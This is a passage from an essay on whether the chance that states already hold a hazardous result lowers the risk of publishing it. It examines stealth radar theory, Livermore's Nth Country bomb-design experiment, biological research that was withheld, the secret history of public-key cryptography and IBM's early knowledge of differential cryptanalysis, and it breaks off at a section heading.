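*Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Pyotr Ufimtsev, 1962) explains how waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. Ordinary optics describes reflection from a broad surface reasonably well, but it leaves out the extra electric currents that arise near an edge and die away quickly with distance. Ufimtsev showed how to include them. He worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, but the Soviet air force neither classified his book nor used it, Richelson writes. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 and cleared the translation for public release.

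American designers soon needed such a theory. In 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by 90%. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the designers had to make the aircraft's echo 10,000 times weaker at any given distance. Changing the aircraft's shape weakened the echo more than coating it with absorbent materials did, and to choose a shape the designers had to calculate how it would reflect radar waves.

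Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft maker Lockheed, found what he needed in Ufimtsev's book. His manager, Ben Rich, later called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Lockheed went on to build the F-117. Westwick writes that engineers at Northrop, the rival company that built the B-2, made particular use of the theory, though the story usually ends with Lockheed.

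A Soviet official could have said correctly in 1975 that his country already had Ufimtsev's result, but the country had not used it to design a stealth aircraft. The United States had spent heavily on radar theory since the 1950s and still gained from the Soviet book, which suggests that publication can help even a very strong state. Americans might have found the same mathematics without the book, but nobody knows how much later.

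The published theory was far from enough to build a stealth aircraft, though. The F-117 first flew nineteen years after the book appeared and ten years after the translation. Lockheed and Northrop also needed powerful computers, absorbent materials, electronic flight controls and a great deal of government money, so a poorer country with the same book would not have built such an aircraft.

### Designing a bomb from open sources

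The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how far open literature could take an outsider. Four countries had the bomb when the project began in May 1964, so "states already have it" was true, but the US government was worried about the countries that didn't. President Kennedy had warned a year earlier that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

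Livermore chose physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use only published sources, with unclassified help in running computer calculations. They had to communicate in writing with the committee overseeing them, so that they couldn't tell from its members' reactions whether they were on the right track.

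They could have designed a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima fairly quickly. Instead they chose a plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal inwards, partly because they found the problem more interesting. Two reviewers said a real government might have cared more about quick results. After about three person-years of work, the group had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. Dobson and Selden did not learn until after their final briefing at Livermore that it would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, describes the project from declassified records.

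The experiment is strong evidence that a few able people can recover a closely guarded design from open sources, but weaker evidence that anyone could. The laboratory placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they had the use of its computers. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos. Bostrom counts a demonstration that something is possible as valuable information, even without details.

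A country with their design would still have been a long way from a weapon. It would have needed a reactor and processing plants to make plutonium, at an estimated cost of $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The designers also saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

US officials evidently thought the design dangerous anyway. When they declassified parts of the official account, Frank, Dobson and colleagues' *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), they removed even the list of unclassified publications the physicists had used. Anyone could have read those works in a library, but the list would have created an attention hazard by showing a would-be bomb maker which ones to read.

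### What papers leave out

James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, rejected a popular post-war belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He told officials that stolen blueprints might reveal some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. Blueprints leave out what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't easily write down. In bomb making, these include shaping a blast wave precisely and judging whether a design is sound.

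Aircraft builders had the same experience. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret development division, said the Soviets could not have copied his SR-71 spy plane even with its blueprints, because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. The radar-absorbing materials on stealth aircraft changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, and workers had to learn how to handle them. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and still failed with anthrax in 1993. It sprayed a harmless vaccine strain from the top of a Tokyo building, in a liquid so thick that the drops tended to fall straight to the ground.

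This is a better argument for publishing than an appeal to secret programmes, because it applies to all attackers and researchers can test it. They can give a paper to capable outsiders and see how far they get, much as Livermore did. But tacit knowledge also counts against the discount. If papers alone rarely provide a capability, a state that merely knows the idea may not be able to use it, so the researcher has less reason to assume that the state already has the capability.

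The argument is weaker for software than for bombs or germs. Anyone who copies a working program can use it without the programmer's skill or any special materials. Authors who worry about this can publish the idea and withhold the code, so that less capable attackers have to do the programming themselves. That protection shrinks as AI models get better at turning a written method into a working program.

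### A convenient claim that is hard to refute

Researchers want to publish. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers, and that funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public. Believing that states surely already have a result removes an obstacle to publishing it. That doesn't make the belief false, but it's a reason to ask for evidence beyond the researcher's confidence.

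The belief is also hard to test. If nobody can find a trace of the secret programme, a believer can say it is well hidden, and if officials seem surprised by a result, a believer can say they may be pretending. No observation could count against the claim for someone who accepts both explanations.

Defenders of publication can fairly reply that predictions of harm have the same fault. If no known attack follows a paper, attackers may be waiting or may have escaped detection. If an attack does follow, nobody may be able to show that it depended on the paper. Withholding can be convenient too, since a laboratory that keeps its data private keeps its competitors behind.

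In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence from publication so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than the researchers feared. A scientist commenting on the episode wrote that it was unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.

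Lewis and colleagues nevertheless think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. How much more depends on the worst case. They saw the toxin mainly as a possible terror weapon, and leaned towards at least limited disclosure. They wanted a stronger justification for publishing a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers inserted a gene into mousepox, a virus of mice, and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Someone might do the same with smallpox, a related virus that kills about 30% of the people it infects.

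Some experts defended the mousepox paper, saying that it showed vaccines alone would not be enough and that it had prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Other Australian scientists thought the result predictable. If they were right, a skilled weapons programme might have reached it unaided, but an unskilled group would still have gained from reading it.

### What others can infer from silence

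Withholding results can also reveal secret work. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Soviet spies had already reported on British atomic research, so it is uncertain how much his letter mattered.

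Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and invest more in it. Censorship can have a similar effect on the public. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Flyorov could draw his conclusion because a whole field had stopped publishing. A single laboratory that withholds one result leaves no such gap, unless it has already announced the work or usually publishes everything. Flyorov could also infer from the missing papers only that the Americans probably had a project, not how to build a bomb. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to consider the hazard before they start an experiment, when they can still change their plans without anyone noticing.

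## Public-key cryptography: the agency was first and made little of it

GCHQ routinely kept its work on codes secret, so when one of its staff made a major discovery in 1970, there was no sudden stop in publication to alert outsiders, as there had been for Flyorov in 1942. The agency disclosed the discovery only in December 1997. By then academics had independently found and published the same methods, and companies were using them to protect trade on the internet. So a state already had the result when the academics published, but they had no way of knowing it.

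### The problem of sharing keys

Traditionally, two people who want to exchange coded messages need the same secret key, which they must first share by a safe route, such as a courier. If every pair among 1,000 people needs its own key, the group needs 499,500 keys. Managing such large numbers of keys was a problem for the armed forces in the 1960s, according to Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

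In a public-key system, each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key will decrypt it. A thousand people therefore need only a thousand pairs of keys, and no couriers to deliver secret keys between them.

Such a system needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, for example, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product if they are large enough.

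### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

James Ellis worked in the branch of GCHQ that made codes for the British government and armed forces. Like everyone else, he assumed that sender and recipient had to share a secret, until he came across a Bell Telephone report from October 1944. It proposed that the recipient of a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, while the recipient, who knew what he had added, could subtract it. The sender needed no secret. Ellis concluded that a recipient could gain an advantage over an eavesdropper by taking part in the encryption. One night in bed he wondered whether ordinary coded messages could work the same way, and he proved in a few minutes that they could.

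Ellis set out his proof for his colleagues in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (1970). It uses three enormous tables, and anyone may own copies of them, including the eavesdropper.

1. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the entry he finds.
2. The sender looks up that entry together with the message in the second table, and sends back the coded message he finds there.
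3. The recipient looks up the coded message together with his original random number in the third table, and finds the message.

The eavesdropper sees both transmissions but not the random number. To read a message of 100 bits, or about 20 letters, he would have to search 2^100 entries, or roughly 10^30. Nobody could build tables that large either, and Ellis stressed that he had shown only that a solution could exist. He had looked for a practical one and failed, though he felt "tantalisingly near to success at times".

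The search needed number theory, which Ellis admitted was not his strength. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 with a Cambridge mathematics degree, and that November he solved the problem in a very short paper, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973). In his method, the recipient chooses two primes and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message, a number smaller than N, to the power N, divides the result by N and transmits the remainder.

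Suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so that N is 35, and the message is 2. The sender calculates 2^35, which is 34,359,738,368. Dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 18, so the sender transmits 18. The recipient knows the primes and can work with each of them separately:

- For the prime 7, he needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 5 and divides by 6, which is one less than 7. That number is 5, because 25 is four sixes and 1 over. He raises 18 to the power 5 and divides by 7, which leaves 2.
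- For the prime 5, he needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 7 and divides by 4, which is one less than 5. That number is 3, because 21 is five fours and 1 over. He raises 18 to the power 3 and divides by 5, which also leaves 2.

The message must therefore leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and by 5, and the only such number below 35 is 2. The method works because the remainders of successive powers repeat in a cycle. Anyone who knows the primes knows how long the cycles are and can choose a power that recovers the message. An eavesdropper who has only N must first find its factors. Factoring 35 is trivial, but Cocks estimated that the work would grow with the fourth root of N, which means about 2^250 steps for a 1,000-bit number.

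A couple of months later, a colleague proposed a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). It works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back, the sender removes the first lock and posts the box again, and the recipient removes the second. Each lock stands for raising the message, written as a number, to a secret power, and the two people can apply and undo these powers in any order.

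Malcolm Williamson later found a simpler scheme, in which two people agree on a key by sending each other one number. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly chooses 6, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The other secretly chooses 7 and sends 11. The first raises 11 to the power 6, the second raises 15 to the power 7, and after dividing by 17 both have a remainder of 8, which becomes their key. With large numbers, an eavesdropper who sees what they send has no known practical way to work back to the secret powers. People often date this exchange to 1974, but Williamson's paper from that year contains only the padlock method. He wrote the exchange down in August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976). Ellis says he had thought of it much earlier, but gives no date.

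### The length of the lead

In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea at a computer conference, without a working method. The next month Ellis wrote in a classified paper that the idea was achievable but that the two Americans had little idea how to do it. A month later they had a method, according to *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre. It was nearly identical to Williamson's exchange, and they published it in November in *New Directions in Cryptography*. Ellis had misjudged how close outsiders were, even though he knew the answer. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the method now known as RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

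| Step | Secret work | Open work | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared secret is necessary | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A method that relies on secret powers | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
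| The two-message key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

These leads are the gaps between the dates of written papers, so the last could be too short by a year or two if Williamson was slow to write his idea down. Even so, the secret lead was clearly shrinking. GCHQ took 46 months to go from Ellis's proof to a working method, while open researchers took about ten months to go from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. Any mathematician could try the problem once it was in print, whereas GCHQ seems to have mostly been waiting for the right person to see it, since Cocks solved it in the year he joined the agency.

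For some years the dates depended on GCHQ's word. The agency at first released only retyped versions of the papers, and the chair of the British Society for the History of Mathematics complained that nobody could rule out alterations (Campbell, 1999, *Going to war over prime numbers*). In 2016 GCHQ's director released two of Ellis's papers from 1970 (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*). A scan of Ellis's report with its original "SECRET" markings is now public, and NSA documents from 1976 and 1981 also credit the British, so there is little reason left to doubt the dates.

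### What GCHQ did not have

GCHQ had no digital signatures. To sign a document, a person applies her private key to it, and anyone can use her public key to check that she did. Cocks's method already allowed this. In the example above, the recipient could have signed the number 18 by publishing 2. Anyone could then have raised 2 to the power N and checked that the remainder was 18, but with large primes only the recipient could have found the number to publish. According to Schneier, the idea didn't occur to the British. They also didn't anticipate a family of public-key methods that Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle presented in 1977, although these turned out to be weak.

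Schneier also argues that the British did not see their discovery as a way to distribute keys, but this seems to be wrong. Ellis began with the armed forces' trouble with keys, and in his 1970 report he called setting keys remotely "one very profitable use" of such a system.

The British lacked confidence that public-key cryptography would work well enough. In his paper on the key exchange, Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure. He guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce each key, though he thought special hardware could make it much faster. He also hoped that someone who knew more number theory would choose suitable numbers, and regretted that he couldn't follow the open literature on how hard calculations are. Campbell points out that an academic in the same position could have asked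 the best people in the world for help.

The NSA had similar doubts. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of classified lectures for new staff, explains why the agency had not adopted public keys. Nobody had proved that factoring was hard. Keys would need about 1,000 bits, a single transmission error would ruin a whole message, and an impostor could send out his own key under somebody else's name. Boak concluded that the NSA was not ready to accept the method "as a wave of the future", though it might be useful for sending ordinary keys to small groups.

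The Americans built their first military device that used public keys, a secure telephone called the STU-III, only in the 1980s. Some government engineers had learned of the technique from the press. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties told Campbell that he first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American*, like everybody else, and started work at once. By 1986 American monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan used RSA. Publication had helped a government whose own codebreakers already knew the mathematics. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) reports that Ellis told Diffie, "You people made much more of it than we did."

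### Did the NSA have it in the 1960s?

Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, said that his agency had discovered public-key cryptography before the academics. He offered no evidence, and accounts of his claim differ. Peterson's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2013) puts the supposed discovery a decade before Diffie and Hellman's, while Campbell puts it in the early 1970s. The later date would be consistent with the NSA having simply heard about it from GCHQ.

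Another version of the claim comes from a 1993 meeting in honour of Gus Simmons, a specialist in the control of nuclear weapons. One speaker, Jim Frazer, traced the NSA's invention of public-key cryptography to a 1962 memorandum in which President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons. Simmons nodded vigorously, but he had told the same audience that he first read about the technique in *Scientific American*, so he can hardly have known first-hand what the NSA was doing in the 1960s.

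Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, later studied a censored memorandum by Kennedy's science adviser. In an uncensored sentence, the adviser wrote that the equipment would deter troops from using the weapons without authority. Bellovin suspects that the government wanted to prove who had given an order, which a digital signature can do, and that this need led the NSA to invent public-key cryptography. But an ordinary lock could also deter troops, and the government could have wanted such proof without the NSA inventing a way to provide it.

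The documents that point to GCHQ are much stronger evidence. In October 1976 an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work in an internal memorandum and traced their method to Williamson's 1974 paper. In the fullest copy of the 1981 lectures that the NSA has released, Boak writes that a British colleague had proposed the identical idea five years before it became public, and that both agencies had studied it ever since. The NSA cut that paragraph from another copy. A few people at the agency may have made the discovery earlier without Boak and Arenth being allowed to know. But unless a document showing this turns up, the best reading is that GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and the NSA learned of it from GCHQ.

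### American attempts to restrain open work

The NSA was very concerned about the publication of public-key cryptography even though two states already had it, which suggests that their having it did not make publication harmless. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, warned that commercial products with public keys might be harder to break than existing ones, and that a better-educated world would erode the agency's technical lead. Boak gave a similar reason for the agency's opposition to unrestricted academic work, saying that good American mathematicians might teach the countries whose messages it read to protect them better.

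The most threatening attempt at restraint was a letter sent in July 1977 to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned that publishing work on encryption might break arms export laws. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

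Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff had refused to say. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that publication was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for him. That October Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference while they stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action. By then it was too late to contain the main ideas. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that the inventors of RSA had offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests. The NSA had approved the application for the grant that paid for Rivest's work, because its wording was too general for the agency to see the danger.

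The government had more power over patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), an official who wanted such an order needed only to be of the opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. After protests in the press, the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978.

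Inman then tried to get a law against publishing sensitive work on codes, but Congress did not want one. He got a voluntary system instead. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no access to secret information and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, and remain free to ignore the agency's advice. Davida dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

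By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that a paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through. The system lasted about ten years, until there was too much open work on encryption for it to continue.

### What publication changed

Before 1976 hardly anyone outside the two agencies could set up a secure connection with a stranger. Afterwards anyone with a computer and some mathematics could, in principle. This gave banks and shops protection against thieves, but it also gave foreign governments and criminals a better way to hide their messages from the NSA. Both uses relied on the same mathematics, so nobody could have published only the harmless part.

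The harm came more slowly than the agency had feared. Inman later said there had been almost no demand for encryption outside governments, and that foreigners had encrypted fewer of their messages than the NSA had projected. Hellman added that people who did use good encryption often made mistakes that let an agency read their messages. Inman was asked decades later whether he would make the same decisions again, and said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to companies as well as to the government.

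Publication therefore looks like the right decision in hindsight, because the benefits were very large and the harm was limited by how few people hurried to use the methods. These reasons are unrelated to GCHQ's lead.

### The right discount in 1976

American officials saw harm in other people being able to hide their messages from the NSA. How much to discount that harm depends on who already had the method. In a rough calculation with invented shares, the two agencies' prior knowledge adds little to the discount.

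| Actor | Share of the feared harm | Chance that it already had the method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and GCHQ | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Other foreign governments | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Criminals and private users | 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 12.5 |

The Soviet Union gets a fairly small share because it already had good codes of its own. When Boak discussed which details of American cipher machines to keep secret, he called it a trap to think only of the Soviet Union, since information of little use to it could be "of extreme value to other countries".

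The 50% chance is generous, because nobody has produced evidence of a Soviet discovery. Boak noted in 1981 that the NSA had yet to see any unclassified Soviet document on cryptography. But GCHQ and the American academics independently found nearly the same methods within a few years of each other, so another country with strong mathematicians could well have found them too. The discount would rise to 22.5% if the Soviet Union certainly had the method and fall to 2.5% if it certainly did not.

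So a discount of between 2.5% and 22.5% would have been reasonable in 1976, almost all of it for the Soviet Union. A researcher who had learned GCHQ's secret would have had no reason to apply a larger one, because the officials feared neither of the agencies that had the method.

Somebody in a country that the NSA spied on might have worried instead that publication would help the Americans and British hide their own messages better. Those two states already had the method, which would have justified a large discount to the estimated risk of publishing. The discount should still have been less than 100%, because neither country's agency had put the method to use and American engineers built their first devices only after the academics had published.

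## Differential cryptanalysis: a long lead, kept on purpose and uneven

GCHQ made little use of public-key cryptography before outsiders found it. IBM did much more with differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. In the early 1970s its engineers used the method to strengthen a cipher that banks came to rely on, and after talking to the NSA they kept it secret for 18 years. Supporters of the discount will struggle to find a better example of a long secret lead. But IBM's reason for secrecy made sense only if other countries lacked the method, and the lead didn't extend to every other kind of attack.

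### How DES encrypts a block

Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the cipher began with a bank that wanted to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without protection, a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. The US government adopted IBM's design as DES in 1977, for civilian use.

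DES is a block cipher, meaning it encrypts a message in fixed-length blocks and uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Each block is 64 bits long, and the key is 56 bits long. DES splits each block into two halves, then repeats the following steps 16 times. Each repetition is called a round.

1. Expand the right half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some of them, and combine the result with 48 bits of the key.
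2. Pass the result through eight S-boxes, which are fixed tables that each replace six bits with four.
3. Shuffle the 32 bits that come out and combine them with the left half.
4. Swap the two halves.

The combining operation, called XOR, compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 7 is 0111 in binary and 10 is 1010, so their XOR is 1101, or 13.

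Apart from the S-boxes, which are eight small tables of numbers, DES only moves bits around and XORs them. Without the S-boxes, every encrypted bit would be the XOR of certain message bits and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations. The strength of DES therefore depends heavily on the numbers in the tables. The government published the tables but not IBM's reasons for choosing the numbers.

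### Following a difference through a cipher

An attacker who tries to follow one message through DES soon loses track of it, because every round mixes in unknown key bits. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker instead tracks only the difference (XOR) between two messages, which stays the same when the same key bits are XORed into both. For example, 4 and 5 have an XOR of 1. XORing each with 11 gives 15 and 14, which also have an XOR of 1.

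The S-boxes do change differences, but some changes are more likely than others. The top row of DES's fifth S-box, which Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, prints in full, can serve as a small S-box with four bits in and four out. Its 16 inputs form eight pairs that differ by 1:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 12 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 and 1 | 5 |
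| 4 and 5 | 7 and 10 | 13 |
| 6 and 7 | 11 and 6 | 13 |
| 8 and 9 | 8 and 5 | 13 |
| 10 and 11 | 3 and 15 | 12 |
| 12 and 13 | 13 and 0 | 13 |
| 14 and 15 | 14 and 9 | 7 |

Four of the eight pairs give outputs that differ by 13, so an input difference of 1 becomes an output difference of 13 half the time.

A difference table lists such counts for every input difference. These are the four rows where the inputs differ in one bit. Each row counts all 16 inputs, so each pair counts twice. Output differences that never occur in these rows are left out.

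| Input difference | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a toy cipher XORs a 4-bit message with a first key, applies this S-box, XORs the result with a second key, applies the S-box again and XORs the result with a third key. The keys are 11, 10 and 6, but the attacker doesn't know them. She can find the third as follows:

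1. She has all 16 possible messages encrypted and sorts them into eight pairs that differ by 1.
2. The first key doesn't change the differences, so she knows that half the pairs differ by 13 after the first S-box. The second key doesn't change this either.
3. She guesses the third key, uses the guess to work backwards through the last S-box, and counts how many pairs differ by 13 at that point.

The messages 15 and 14, for example, encrypt to 6 and 4. If she guesses that the third key is 6, undoing the last XOR gives 0 and 2. The S-box produces these from 13 and 0, which differ by 13 as predicted. If she guesses 7, she gets 1 and 3, which the S-box produces from 3 and 10, and those differ by 9. Over all eight pairs, the correct guess gives a difference of 13 four times. The guesses 3 and 4 give it twice, and no other guess gives it more than once. She has found the third key with 16 guesses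 instead of trying all 4,096 combinations of the three keys, and she can find the other two by similar tests.

To attack DES, an attacker needs a pattern of likely differences that continues through most of the 16 rounds. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) uses one that affects three S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. The differences cancel out at all three with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The pattern covers 13 rounds, and the differences have to cancel in six of them, which happens with probability of about 1 in 2^47. The attack therefore takes roughly 2^47 messages.

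### Sixteen years between IBM and the open literature

Coppersmith writes that IBM's team knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The team chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of its rules was that if two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, so that a small difference quickly spreads to more S-boxes. The difference table above follows this rule, with no columns for 1, 2, 4 or 8, the differences in which only one bit changes. Another rule was that no input difference could lead to the same output difference in more than a quarter of cases. The small S-box breaks this rule only because it is a quarter of the real one.

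The NSA evaluated the design and recommended changes, and IBM altered the S-boxes. IBM's chief designer, Walter Tuchman, said at a public workshop that he had changed them to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. Some critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher or added a trap door for its own use, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the successor to the bureau that issued DES. In 1976, researchers including Diffie and Hellman worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the S-boxes, but they did not publish the attack that the rules were meant to resist.

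Open researchers came close to the attack in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, were working on the method by then. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES but did not explain how it worked. The two revealed the method in August 1990 at Crypto, the field's main American conference.

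Within days, the programmer John Gilmore concluded in a newsgroup post, *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* (Gilmore, 1990), that the designers of DES had known about the attack or something like it. His reasons were that the attack beat trying every key if DES had 15 rounds but not if it had 16, and that almost any change to the design made DES weaker. Two years later, Biham and Shamir found a way to attack all 16 rounds. In their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) recount that Coppersmith told them shortly before it went to press that IBM had known about the method since 1974. They asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew, and he refused to say.

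The secret lead was therefore about 16 years, more than twice as long as GCHQ's lead with the idea of public keys. The NSA may have known the method even earlier. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (Farquhar, 2008), Farquhar, a security specialist, recalls an Australian intelligence officer telling him that Gus Simmons had publicly dated the NSA's knowledge to about 1965. Farquhar looked hard for such a statement but could not find one. It is unclear whether IBM discovered the method itself or learned it from the NSA, and Tuchman's remark about a new requirement is consistent with either.

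### What the attack cost

Biham and Shamir's attack on the full DES needs about 2^47 chosen plaintexts, or 140 trillion messages that the attacker picks and gets the victim's machine to encrypt. A machine that encrypted 40 million bits a second would take about seven years to encrypt them all. Analysing the results is much easier, requiring about as much computing as 2^37 encryptions.

Exhaustive search, or trying every key, takes up to 2^55 encryptions, because a symmetry in DES halves the number of keys to try. That is 256 times the 2^47 figure for differential cryptanalysis. But exhaustive search can run entirely on the attacker's own computers and needs only one or two messages from the victim. Coppersmith therefore called a direct comparison of the two numbers misleading, and considered the new attack infeasible in practice.

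Exhaustive search eventually made DES obsolete. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, with some luck. Diffie and Hellman, early critics of DES, had estimated in the 1970s that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day.

This weakness may help explain why the NSA was willing to see the S-boxes strengthened. A rich agency could hope to try every key, while poorer attackers could neither do that nor use a mathematical shortcut. According to a mailing-list post, *FOI of NSA's cryptanalysis of DES*, a Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Landau reports a different explanation from IBM, that its engineers wanted eight of the original 64 key bits for detecting errors. The committee's full report is still classified,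 so we can only guess at the NSA's motive.

### Ciphers whose designers lacked the method

Because of IBM's preparations, publication did little harm to users of DES. Designers who had not known about the attack fared much worse.

The Japanese telephone company NTT presented FEAL as better than DES in several respects. Den Boer broke the first, four-round version with 100 to 10,000 chosen messages. NTT doubled the number of rounds, and Biham and Shamir broke that version too. Their method worked against versions with up to 31 rounds, almost twice as many as DES has.

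Biham and Shamir also attacked shortened versions of three other ciphers, Khafre, REDOC-II and LOKI, and of N-Hash, a function that produces short fingerprints of messages. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, designed Khafre. In March 1990 he offered $1,000 to the first person to break a two-pass version of Snefru, his fingerprint function, and Biham and Shamir had broken it by August. Even a very good academic cryptographer had evidently not known the attack that IBM had used sixteen years earlier.

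Biham and Shamir could also attack an eight-round version of Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher. This suggests that IBM learned differential cryptanalysis, or at least how to defend against it, between designing Lucifer and finishing DES.

Anyone who used one of the weak ciphers before 1990 was exposed to a state that knew the method. No public document shows that the NSA read messages encrypted with FEAL, but it would have known how to try. The designers learned from publication what was wrong, and later designers could test their ciphers against the attack. Landau writes that the attack often determined the number of rounds in the candidates to replace DES.

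### Why IBM kept quiet

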